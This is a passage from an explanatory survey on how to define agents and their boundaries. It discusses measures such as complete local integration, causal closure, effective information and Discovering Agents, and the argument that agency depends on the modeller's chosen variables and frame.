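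Another objection is that both leaks depend on a probability distribution over histories of the world. If a self-sustaining pattern glides through an otherwise empty simulation, so little happens that many ways of dividing up the scene will show little leakage, including some that cut the pattern in half. To tell a robust boundary from an accidental one, the histories must include events that could break it, such as bullets that the pattern dodges. But then someone has to decide which events to include and how often they happen.

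An uneventful history can be misleading, as in the two-bit world where both bits copy the environment. If the system's bit is counted as viscera with no boundary, infiltration is 1 bit at the first step and zero once the two bits match, although the system still copies the environment at every step. Over a long run, the average is close to zero and the maximum is 1 bit. A modeller who started recording after the first step would get zero for both.

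Flipping the environment's bit would expose the leak, because the system would change too. The same critic therefore argued for grounding boundaries in a causal model and testing them by intervention. The model would contain the stable mechanisms of the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions, and those mechanisms would determine which histories are realistic. This is a better basis than the events that happened to be recorded, but the modeller must still decide which mechanisms to include. For example, a soap bubble's boundary survives a light draught but not a pin, so its score depends on whether the model includes pins.

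## What if an agent is not a fixed set of variables?

To measure leaks across a boundary, a modeller must be able to follow the boundary from one moment to the next. This is difficult for a glider in the Game of Life, which keeps moving to new cells. If the modeller defines the system as the cells the glider covers now, the glider soon moves out of the system and into the environment. Defining it as every cell on the glider's path is no better, since nearly all of those cells are empty at any given moment.

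An organism is also hard to identify with a fixed set of variables. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (2016), Biehl, Ikegami and Polani imagine a model that tracks every particle in the biosphere. A bacterium takes in some particles and expels others, so a modeller who follows its original particles ends up tracking waste in its surroundings. If the model's variables describe fixed regions of space instead, the bacterium swims out of its original region.

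Krakauer and colleagues let the set of variables change over time, but their measures average over every possible history, so the set chosen for each moment has to be the same in every history. If the Game of Life starts from a different arrangement, the glider will be somewhere else, or there may be no glider. A bacterium that could swim either left or right would need a different set of variables for each case.

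### Patterns as candidates

*Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017) replaces sets of variables with *spatiotemporal patterns*. A pattern assigns values to particular variables at particular times and leaves everything else unspecified. For example, "a is 0 at step 1 and b is 0 at step 2" is a pattern. The whole history of one glider is also a pattern, which specifies different cells at each step. But values for randomly chosen cells at random times also form a pattern, so the theory needs a rule for picking out the patterns whose parts belong together.

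Under the proposed rule, every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. Finding an arm makes it much more likely that a body is attached, but hardly affects the chance of finding a rock nearby. The rule also applies to parts at different times. For example, an arm now makes it more likely that there will be a body a moment later.

To turn this into a number, split a pattern x into parts x₁, …, x_k. The *specific local integration* of that split is

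log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) · … · p(x_k)) ]

where p(x) is the probability that the whole pattern occurs, and the product below it is what that probability would be if the parts were independent. *Complete local integration* is the lowest value over all the ways of splitting the pattern into two or more parts. Biehl and colleagues count a pattern as an entity if this lowest value is above zero.

Suppose a fair coin toss sets a bit, which keeps its value. The pattern "0 at all three steps" has probability 1/2. Splitting it into three single steps gives log₂((1/2)/(1/8)) = 2 bits, and splitting it into two parts gives log₂((1/2)/(1/4)) = 1 bit. The smaller value, 1 bit, is the pattern's complete local integration. If we add the value of an unrelated fair bit at one step, the probability of the whole pattern falls to 1/4. Separating the unrelated bit from the rest gives log₂((1/4)/(1/4)) = 0 bits,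 so the enlarged pattern is not an entity.

The three-unit example, where a and b swap values and c keeps its own, shows how this differs from scoring variables:

| Pattern over three steps | Probability | Fully split (bits) | Lowest split (bits) | Entity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, c = 0, c = 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| a = 0, then b = 0, then a = 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| a = 0, a = 0, a = 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | No |
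| a = b = 0 at every step | 1/4 | 4 | 0 | No |

The second pattern follows one value back and forth between a and b, much as a glider moves between cells. The third stays with one variable and fails, because a's value at the middle step came from b. The last row is more surprising, because informational closure and integrated information theory both select the pair {a, b}, but here the pair is just two independent values passing each other. The measure tracks what moves through the variables, not the machinery that moves it. This suits a glider, but an organism is also machinery, so it is less clear that the measure would treat it as one thing.

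The scores also depend on the starting distribution. If c starts at 0 nine times in ten, the pattern of three 0s scores 0.15 bits and the pattern of three 1s scores 3.32 bits, even though the same rule preserves both. The parts of an entity also don't have to affect each other. If a single coin toss sets two bits that never interact, a pattern containing both can be an entity because of their shared origin.

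### What a definition of entities has to allow

Biehl gives a more general argument against fixed sets of variables. Every agent is an entity, so a definition of entities must not rule out anything that a known agent does. If there is a green agent somewhere, a definition on which all entities are blue is wrong. Biehl applies this to gliders and lifelike structures in chemical simulations, and arrives at three requirements:

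- *Compositionality*: an entity can have parts in different places and at different times.
- *Degree-of-freedom traversal*: an entity can occupy different variables at different times, as a glider does when it moves.
- *Counterfactual variation*: different histories can contain different entities. They may occupy the same variables with different values, or they may occupy different variables. One history may contain an entity where another contains none.

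A set of variables can meet the first two requirements if its membership changes over time, but it cannot meet the third. Friston's particle soup does somewhat better, because he calculated the blanket from the interactions in a particular run. But Biehl points out that this method doesn't establish that the blankets at successive moments belong to the same thing. If one cluster weakened while another strengthened, the eight "internal" particles could suddenly be eight different ones, and the method would still treat them as the same organism.

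Scoring a whole stretch of history at once avoids having to match up the patterns found at each moment afterwards. This could matter when two gliders collide and a third comes out. Either both gliders are gone and something new has formed, or one has absorbed the other and changed its appearance. In principle, complete local integration could distinguish these cases, since only the second should give a single entity that lasts through the collision. Biehl and colleagues have not shown that it does so for actual gliders.

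### Beer's glider

The idea of treating a glider as a pattern extended in time came from Randall Beer, who published two studies of it in 2014. He started from the theory of autopoiesis and did not use probabilities. As Biehl describes the first study, Beer sorted the ways a cell's neighbourhood determines its next state into five kinds of local process. He then mapped the network of processes and cell states that make up the glider and looked for *organisational closure*, which occurs when the same relations between processes and states recur. The glider's boundary consists of the surrounding cells that must be fixed for closure to occur.

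This definition draws the boundary from the glider's own workings, but it leaves some cases awkward. If a glider is disturbed and recovers a few steps later, its organisation has lapsed in between, so by this definition the original glider no longer exists. Beer considered counting a glider as surviving if it could still return to closure, but repeated disturbances might take it further and further from the organisation that defined it. He also considered treating any continued closure as the same individual, but then a blinker (three cells in a row that flip between horizontal and vertical) could turn into a glider without losing its identity.

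Complete local integration avoids these choices because it doesn't require recurring organisation. The drawback is that later stages of an entity need not resemble earlier ones, as long as each makes the other more probable. On this view, a caterpillar and its butterfly could be one entity, but perhaps a log and its ashes could be too.

Beer's second study considered how a glider's surroundings affect it. He grouped together the possible states of the surrounding cells that lead to the same next state of the glider. A glider can respond only to differences between groups, so these groups make up what it can distinguish in the world.

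### Action and perception without a fixed agent

Biehl and Polani's *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) generalises this to worlds that involve chance and to any *entity set*, meaning any collection of patterns that a modeller chooses to count as entities. An entity's environment at a given moment is then everything it does not occupy at that moment.

Action is hard to define because a pattern already includes everything the entity will ever do. Biehl and Polani therefore compare the entity with entities in other possible histories. An entity acts at some step if another possible history contains an entity that occupies the same variables at that step, in exactly the same environment, but differs from it at the next step. The two may differ in their values or in which variables they occupy. Which of the two happens can't be predicted from the environment, because the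 environment is the same in both cases. The action is therefore in a sense unpredictable to every observer inside the world, and the definition doesn't require defining an observer.

This notion of action is weak. Bit c in the three-unit example acts at every step just by keeping its value, because a and b could be in the same states while c held the other value. Biehl and Polani prove that when the agent is a fixed variable S, it can act at a given step exactly when H(S'|E) is above zero, that is, when the environment's present state does not fully determine S's next state. This entropy is the first term of the 2008 autonomy score. By the same test, random events can count as actions. Biehl and Polani expect a good choice of entity set, or a later account of goals, to exclude these.

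This approach defines perception by taking all the entities that have the same past up to the present step and still exist at the next one. It then groups the possible environments by the probabilities that each gives to the entities' next states, and each group is one perception. For a weathervane, two winds that would turn it the same way are the same perception. When the agent is a fixed variable, this reduces to the usual definition of a sensor reading.

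The definition works properly only if two entities with the same past never occur together in one history and then diverge. Biehl and Polani call this condition *non-interpenetration*. Entities selected by complete local integration violate it. When a bit keeps its value for three steps, the pattern covering the first two steps is an entity, and so is the pattern covering all three. They have the same past and both occur, so their futures are not mutually exclusive, and a modeller cannot assign them probabilities that add up to 1. One can keep only a mutually exclusive selection of entities, but in a small example Biehl found that two such selections gave slightly different perceptions.

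### Two bits for three steps

Biehl and colleagues found every entity in two small worlds. Each world has two bits and runs for three steps, so a history consists of six values. There are 203 ways to divide those values into parts, including leaving them all in one part.

In the first world, each bit keeps its starting value. Every history contains eight entities made up of more than one value, four for each bit. One of the four covers all three steps, and the others each cover two steps, including one that covers the first and third but not the second. All eight score exactly 1 bit, and none combines the two bits, as one would hope for bits that never interact. But the three-step patterns score no higher than the two-step ones, and a bit that kept its value for a thousand steps would still score 1 bit.

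In the second world, both bits stay the same with probability 0.97 at each step, and they change to each of the other three combinations with probability 0.01. All 64 histories are now possible, but the four in which nothing changes account for 94% of the probability. In those four, the same eight patterns are still entities, and they score more than ten times as high as any other entity. Some of the new entities include both bits, and others move from one bit to the other. The bits are now slightly informative about each other because the noise acts on them jointly, so if one stays the same, the other is more likely to do so too. The pattern in which both bits keep their values scores about 0.03 bits, compared with 0.97 for either bit alone.

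Biehl found both actions in value and actions in extent among these entities, but wrote that one of them seemed to cast doubt on the motivation for the definition.

The large number of overlapping entities makes agents hard to count. Biehl and colleagues' *disintegration theorem* suggests a way to choose among them. It concerns the splits of an entire history that have no finer version with an equal or lower score. Every part of such a split is either a single value or an entity, and every entity in the history appears in at least one of these splits. The entities are therefore also the pieces one gets by looking for ways to divide a history into nearly independent parts.

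A modeller could keep only the split with the lowest score, an option that Biehl mentions but does not adopt. This works in the first world, where the finest split scoring 0 separates the two bits and gives two entities, each lasting all three steps. In the second world, when nothing changes, separating the bits scores 0.03 and leaving the history whole scores 0, so the only entity would be the entire history of the world. The modeller could accept a score of 0.03, but would then have to choose a tolerance, as with informational closure.

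### How far the method reaches

Complete local integration is extremely hard to compute. A pattern that fixes a three-by-three block of cells for three steps, roughly enough to contain a glider briefly, has more than 5 × 10²⁰ possible splits. For a seven-by-seven Game of Life over three steps, Biehl and colleagues estimate that just storing the probability of every history would take around 10³⁰ petabytes. They doubt that even cleverer methods could compute the measure exactly for reasonably large systems, and suggest that proofs may be more productive than simulation.

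Their 2016 paper did apply the measure to the Game of Life, on a four-by-four grid whose edges join up, but only for the split into single cells. A pattern must have a positive score on this split to be an entity, but a positive score is far from sufficient. For example, the constant bit with an unrelated bit attached scores 2 bits when fully split, although its complete local integration is 0.

In one run with a moving shape, Biehl and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring pattern that specified 14 cells at each of three steps. The best one scored 54.4 and used different cells at different steps. When they moved the starting arrangement down by one cell, the same pattern, shifted down with it, also scored 54.4, while the values now in the original cells scored only 39.8. This shows that the score can follow something that moves, but the two scores of 54.4 had to match because the rule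 is the same everywhere on the grid. Biehl and colleagues call their results inconclusive about structures that matter for agents. They had hoped to recover familiar objects such as the blinker, but the grid was too small.

If the method turns out to work for gliders, it will answer part of the circularity objection, because nobody has to say in advance which variables belong to the agent. The boundary can also move, change size or be absent from some histories. The rule tests every candidate, which a proper answer to the objection requires.

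The modeller still has to choose the rule that picks out entities. The definitions of action and perception accept any entity set, including a list of patterns that someone picked because they looked alive. Complete local integration is a principled way to make the list, but Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no independent problem to which its entities are the solution. Without one, they say, the entities may be artefacts of a mistaken approach.

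Being an entity is also far from enough to be an agent. Soap bubbles should count as entities, and bits that never change already do. Biehl doesn't define the pursuit of goals, so the theory can't yet distinguish a bacterium from a soap bubble. The theory also assumes a given list of variables and, as stated in the 2016 paper, something like space and time.

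## Does the choice of variables raise the same problem?

Biehl's patterns can move from one variable to another, but someone still has to supply the variables. A search over partitions also needs them supplied in advance. In the three-unit example, where a and b swap values and c keeps its own, the modeller can try all six ways of sorting the bits into system and environment without explaining why the world should be described by those three bits.

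Other bits would do just as well. Define

u = a XOR b
v = a

where XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The change loses no information, because a is just v, and b is u XOR v. Swapping a and b doesn't affect whether they differ, so u' = u. The next value of a is the present value of b, so v' = u XOR v. With the same fair coin tosses at the start, the two descriptions score as follows, in bits:

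| Old system | A* | nC | New system | A* | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0 | 1 | {u} | 1 | 0 |
| {b} | 0 | 1 | {v} | 0 | 1 |
| {c} | 1 | 0 | {c} | 1 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 2 | 0 | {u, v} | 2 | 0 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 1 | {u, c} | 2 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 1 | 1 | {v, c} | 1 | 1 |

Neither a nor b could be predicted from its own past, but u can be predicted perfectly from its own past alone. With the original variables, the rule that accepts only the smallest closed groups selected {a, b} and {c}. With the new variables, it selects {u} and {c}, and v belongs to no individual.

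This is less of a problem than it seems for A* and nC, because {a, b} and {u, v} carry the same information and get the same scores. The new description only adds candidates such as u, which was already a feature of the pair but hadn't been scored. The problem is more serious for integration. The simple integration score, which subtracts the parts' self-prediction from the whole's, falls from 2 bits for {a, b} to 1 bit for {u, v}, because u accounts for one bit by itself. IIT's score falls to 0, because u affects v but v doesn't affect u. Both scores depend on cutting the pair into parts, and the two descriptions supply different parts, so the pair has no definite degree of integration until someone chooses the variables.

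The new rules also describe a switch, u, and a lamp, v, that changes at every step while the switch is on and stays as it is while the switch is off. The lamp and switch go through the same sequences of states as the swapping bits, under different names. But each swapping bit affects the other, while the switch controls the lamp and the lamp has no effect on the switch. If an agent has to be the active side of an interaction, the switch is a candidate and neither of the swapping bits is.

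Three bits allow 840 such descriptions, not counting those that only rename bits or exchange 0 and 1. Ten bits have only 1,022 partitions, but the number of descriptions has 2,631 digits. Nobody can try every description, so a modeller needs some reason to prefer certain variables. The objection that the choice is arbitrary applies to variables as well as boundaries, but the objection that the definition is circular doesn't, because choosing a, b and c doesn't name an agent in advance.

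### Variables that someone can set

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *The problem of variable choice* (2016) that some variables are better than others for causal analysis. Among other things, a good variable is a clear target for intervention, and an experimenter can set it regardless of the values of the other variables. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues give modellers similar advice in *Discovering Agents* (2022). It should be clear how to measure and set each variable, its values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another.

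This advice rules out using a, b and u together, since any two of them fix the third. It allows replacing a and b with u and v, because all four combinations of u and v can occur. An experimenter can flip u alone by flipping b, and v alone by flipping both a and b. Having to flip two bits at once is not an objection to using u and v, because with the real lamp the experimenter flips v by touching only the lamp, and has to touch both the lamp and the switch to flip a alone.

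So Woodward's criteria favour variables that are useful for control, and they presuppose a set of interventions that people can make. That seems reasonable in a laboratory, but the visitors to the exoplanet would end up with variables suited to their own instruments.

A preference for simple diagrams doesn't help much either. The diagram for the swapping bits has two arrows and the one for the lamp has three (u to itself, u to v, and v to itself), so counting arrows favours a and b. But the same rule would imply that an actual lamp really consists of two bits swapping values.

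### Choosing the scale with the strongest causes

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed comparing coarse and fine descriptions of a system by their *effective information*. This is the mutual information between the system's present and next states when an experimenter sets it to each possible present state equally often. It is high when different present states reliably lead to different next states. They call it *causal emergence* when a coarse description scores higher than a fine one.

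Suppose a machine has four states. From any of the first three, it jumps at random to one of those three, and from the fourth it stays where it is. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. If we lump the first three states together, the machine has two states, each of which always leads to itself, and its effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has higher effective information because it drops distinctions that make no difference to what happens next.

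However, the gain depends on how the experimenter weights the states. Forcing the four fine-scale states equally often puts the machine in the fourth state a quarter of the time, while forcing the two coarse states equally often puts it there half the time. If the experimenter uses the half-and-half weighting at the fine scale too, the score there is also 1 bit and the gain disappears. The proposal therefore assumes that equal weighting is right at every scale, so the result depends on how finely someone has divided the states.

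Effective information also can't distinguish {a, b} from {u, v}. Each pair has four states and each state leads to a different next state, so both descriptions score 2 bits. A modeller can use effective information to decide how much detail to keep, but not how to divide that detail into variables.

*A macro agent and its actions* applies IIT's search for the most integrated grain to a simulated creature that catches or avoids falling blocks with 97.7% accuracy. At the coarse scale, its brain has two sensors, three hidden units and two motors. At the fine scale, each hidden unit and each motor is a "black box" of 10 to 17 logic gates, making 72 elements including the sensors. For each box, the coarse description keeps only the output gate's state at every fourth update.

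The three hidden units together have an integrated information of 0.213 at the coarse scale, against 0.032 for the 43 gates inside them. Albantakis and her co-authors tested the same cuts at both scales, so that hiding a weak connection inside a unit could not raise the score. The weakest cut falls in the same place at both scales. At the fine scale it disturbs only the two gates it separates, while at the coarse scale it also changes how the units constrain one another.

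The scale also affects the causes found for the creature's actions. The creature moves left when one motor is on and the other is off. At the scale of the gates, each motor's state had its own immediate cause, but the combination of the two states did not. The combination did have a cause at the scale of the coarse units, with a strength of 0.35 bits beyond the causes of its parts.

This shows that a coarse scale can score highest, but not that a search would find it. The researchers built the gates to reproduce a seven-unit network that had evolved in an earlier study, so the favoured scale was there from the start. They acknowledge that they could not check every set of gates and every grain, and that smaller sets or intermediate scales might score higher.

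IIT has a rule that would block the switch from a and b to u and v. Coarse units must come from groups of fine units that do not overlap, and both u and v use a. But the same rule would stop someone who started with u and v from switching to a and b, since both of those use v, so the variables it allows depend on which ones the modeller started with.

### Levels that do without the details

A program that adds two stored numbers gives the same sum whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for levels of description like the program's in systems that nobody designed. They coarse-grain a detailed process X into a process Z and compare two ways of predicting Z.

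The first groups together all the pasts of Z that give the same forecast for Z's future. These groups, with the probabilities of moving between them, make up the *ε-machine* of Z. The second groups the pasts of X instead, again by what they imply for Z's future, and produces a *υ-machine*. If the two machines match, Z is *causally closed*, and no detail of X makes a difference to Z's future unless it already shows up in Z. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of informational closure:

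I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

They also define *computational closure*, which requires the ε-machine of Z to be a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of X. When Z depends only on the present state of X, informational closure implies computational closure, but not vice versa.

This approach works well on the re-described example. A coarse-graining groups states of the whole world, so it doesn't matter whether those states are written with a and b or with u and v. The eight states of the three-unit example can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the same groupings are closed under either description. One of them keeps only u. Another keeps only a, which failed the earlier test for closure but passes this one because the new test uses the whole past. The next value of a equals its value one step before the present, so b adds nothing once two steps of a's history are known. On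 this account, a alone carries out the same computation as the pair.

The ε-machines also remove some spurious levels. A stream of coin tosses is closed because nothing else helps to predict it, but its ε-machine has only one state, so Rosas and colleagues count its computation as trivial. They also count two exact copies of a process as the same computation.

Closure does not identify a single best level. Every level that can do without the details below it is closed, which always includes the fully detailed description and the one that lumps everything into a single state. A closed level also need not do anything, as with the bit u, which is closed but never changes. The analysis takes X as given, and Rosas and colleagues warn that their results are guaranteed to hold under intervention only if X leaves out nothing relevant.

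### Coarse-graining by the system itself

In all these proposals an observer does the grouping, whereas Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, want the system to do it. In their account, an agent compresses its own microscopic details into a few quantities (*internal coarse-graining*), and those quantities then constrain its microscopic behavior (*downward causation*). They stress that this involves no new physical forces.

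One of their examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises. In its usual habitat, a rise in temperature comes shortly before a fall in oxygen, so the bacterium uses the warming as a cue to prepare for low oxygen. When experimenters reversed the correlation, the bacteria evolved a weaker link between temperature and these genes. The bacterium's own regulation therefore groups conditions into "oxygen is about to run out" and "it isn't", and a biologist can discover that grouping or get it wrong.

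The same idea seems to separate the swapping bits from the lamp. The lamp responds to the switch, so u makes a difference inside the device. Nothing in a pair of swapping bits responds to whether they match. But the rule v' = u XOR v is true of both, so one can't tell the devices apart from their sequence of states. One would have to open them up and see which parts act on which, and that requires first deciding what the parts are.

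Horibe and Suzuki set two conditions for agency and offer no quantity to maximise. The system must have a loop of internal coarse-graining and downward causation, and it must have generated its own organisation. They think a bacterium and a large language model both have the loop, but only the bacterium meets the second condition and so counts as an agent. They acknowledge that information-theoretic measures remain external evaluations, and that observers still have to discover the system's variables.

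That leaves a good deal to the observer's judgment. They classify the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine, as a non-agent because it does no internal coarse-graining. Yet they describe the angle of its arms as a macroscopic variable that constrains the steam valve. Another observer could easily say that the angle coarse-grains the engine's motion by summarising it in a single number. They also assign the microscopic variables to "the system" from the start, so their scheme does not find the boundary.

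### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define agents in terms of causes instead of scales, roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets the best price for its product would change that price if it learned that its customers had changed.

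Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%.

The model contains two kinds of variable. *Object-level* variables record what happens, namely the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each of these has a *mechanism* variable that fixes how it depends on the others. The three mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the probable location of the cheese. The experimenter intervenes on the mechanisms as follows:

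1. Change the ice or the location of the cheese, let the mouse find out, and see whether its decision rule changes. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should start going left.
2. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, and repeat the change. If the mouse was choosing for the sake of the consequences, its rule no longer responds. This marks the choice as a decision.
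3. Restore the choice, but make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. The cheese is what it was after.

The procedure does not require the decision and goal variables to be labelled beforehand, which is a real improvement on methods that begin with a labelled agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can change any mechanism in any way.

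The result still depends on which variables the model contains, as Kenton and colleagues show with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines the thermometer, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If a modeller includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, and the goal if the modeller leaves out only correctness. Kenton and colleagues accept this and call a choice of variables a frame for modelling the system.

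The number of agents can also depend on the choice of variables. "Discovering Agents" analyses a learning program in which an "actor" picks actions on the advice of a "critic", which tries to predict the reward. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, while a coarser model contains one, and the paper treats both models as accurate.

### What makes something a mechanism?

Whoever models a mouse has to decide which variables are object-level and which are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, show in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) how much this choice matters. In their version, a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes towards it. One can draw the cheese's location as an object-level variable that influences the mouse's move, or as a mechanism that determines which moves lead to cheese. The causal structure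 is essentially the same in both drawings, but the procedure from *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only in the drawing with mechanisms.

They propose a graded score that needs no such labels. It measures how much better than chance one can predict a variable by assuming that it pursues a goal. The prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the full bit, because its behaviour is as far from chance as always running towards it.

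The score removes one choice, but somebody still has to propose a candidate decision and a candidate target, and the causal model has to contain both.

Kenton and colleagues reply to the labelling problem by supposing that the same mouse is put in the same squares many times and can learn only between rounds. An object-level intervention is then a change in a single round, after learning has settled, so the mouse has no chance to adapt to it. A mechanism intervention is a change that persists through every round, so the mouse can learn about it and adjust.

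They give the example of a gambler who repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a payout. The gambler's policy in round 2 depends on the choice and payout in round 1, and that payout depended on the machine's setting. If the modeller drops the events of round 1 from the diagram, a direct arrow runs from the machine's setting to the gambler's next policy. Merging the two rounds then leaves one setting that influences one policy. The modeller began with only the choices and payouts, and the mechanisms (the setting and the policy) came from whatever linked one round to the next.

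This answer works well where events really do come in rounds, as in a laboratory or a casino. Elsewhere, someone has to decide where a round begins and ends. A commenter on the forum version of *Discovering Agents* also objects that a creature capable of reflection can change its policy in response to a single event. Its policy then changes within a round, which makes the two kinds of variable harder to tell apart for the very creatures most people would call agents.

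The length of the period also affects what counts as the agent. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat goes on switching it as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. By the same reasoning, a reflex that a person cannot unlearn belongs to an agent that includes millions of years of evolution. A modeller who watches for an afternoon would leave out the designers and the evolution, and find no agent in either case.

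## Is agency relative to the observer's choices?

Kenton and colleagues accept that their procedure finds agents only relative to a choice of variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and his co-authors extend the point to every measurement of agency. They treat the dependence on a boundary as a feature of agency itself instead of looking for the right boundary.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* starts from the conditions in *Defining Agency* and splits the last one in two. Under the resulting definition, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that checking each condition requires a prior commitment, and it calls the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

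- *Boundary.* Someone must decide what is inside. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. The boundary of a learning program can include its random-number generator and every layer of its neural network, or only the last few layers. Jiang showed in 2019 that such choices can change which policy is optimal.
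- *Source of action.* Someone must choose the causal variables. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not seem to be the source of its own fall, while a bird does seem to be the source of its wingbeats. But as Kenton and colleagues found, a different set of variables can give a different answer.
- *Goal.* Someone must separate meaningful goals from silly ones. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of outputting 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all, because no action then does better than any other.
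- *Adaptation.* Someone must decide which changes count. A program with a fixed rule changes its output whenever its input changes, so it adapts in one sense. In another sense it never adapts, because the rule stays the same.

Abel and his co-authors say that later work on a science of agency should define frames mathematically, prove the claim formally and compare principles for choosing a frame. One candidate principle is how well a frame helps someone predict or explain a system.

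Their conclusions go further than their argument supports. They call the commitments arbitrary, but a commitment can be necessary without being arbitrary, and their own examples of the wall and the bird suggest that some choices are better than others. They also conclude that *any* measurement of agency depends on a frame, while their supporting claims cover only "nearly all" or "many" systems. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers in some cases.

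The dependence of adaptation on the observer looks more like ambiguity than relativity. Two people who count different changes as adaptation are measuring different properties, and both can be right. Something similar may be true of boundaries, since a person and a person with a stick are different candidates for agency. Abel and his co-authors anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

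### Agents and devices

The idea of choosing a frame by its usefulness goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He distinguished the *physical stance*, which predicts a thing from the laws of physics, from the *intentional stance*, which predicts it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. A "device" description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" description gives a goal that the outputs serve. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

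P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and to whatever is in the cell ahead. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and occasionally makes a mistake. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better:

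| Behaviour of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. Most of the results match what people would probably say. But the random triangle gets a 0.92 probability of being a device, even though neither description fits it. A model that gave each direction a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either description.

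The verdict also depends on which descriptions the modeller includes. In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change its goal. The device score was 64.5. If agents had to keep one goal throughout, the agent score was 92.1, which favours a device by about a trillion to one. If agents could switch goals, the score was 30.3, which favours an agent by about 700 trillion to one. The triangle that turned at walls could not score well as an agent avoiding walls, because the list of goals included only the balloons.

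Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that includes every possible program as a device and gives shorter programs more weight. A program's length depends on the programming language, but its lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. The choice of language therefore affects the predictions less as evidence accumulates.

A device program can also imitate an agent by including a general program for pursuing goals, which weakens this answer to the charge of arbitrariness. If the imitation takes c extra bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed roughly 2^c to 1, however long anyone watches. Penalising slow programs puts the imitation at a greater disadvantage, but Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals,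 so the modeller must choose how to balance the two penalties.

The calculation starts from what they call "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. On the grid, that system is the triangle.

### Interpretations that have to be consistent

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) checks whether a system can be consistently described as having beliefs and a goal, rather than comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision-maker who receives only indirect clues about the state of the world and earns rewards.

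Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation of its internal states. The machine's output depends only on its internal state. An *interpretation map* assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of some imagined world. Under this map, when an input changes the machine's state, Bayes' theorem must give the new belief from the old belief and the input, and the machine's output must be the best action given its belief.

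In their example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden variable equals 1. From state 0, one input takes the machine to 0.25 and the other to 0.67. In the imagined world, the variable has an even chance of becoming 1 at this step, and the first input is three times as likely if the variable stays 0 as if it becomes 1. Bayes' theorem gives exactly 0.25. The second input is twice as likely if the variable becomes 1 as if it stays 0, which gives 0.67.

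The imagined world need not match the real one, so an agent can reason consistently from false beliefs. But this freedom makes interpretations easy to find. For example, a traffic light on a timer that ignores the traffic can be interpreted as an agent whose imagined world is a copy of the timer and whose reward is 1 whenever the light shows the colour that the timer dictates. Under this interpretation, the light always knows the state of its imagined world and always acts optimally. The two conditions allow this, so a modeller who wants to exclude it needs another principle, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* would predict.

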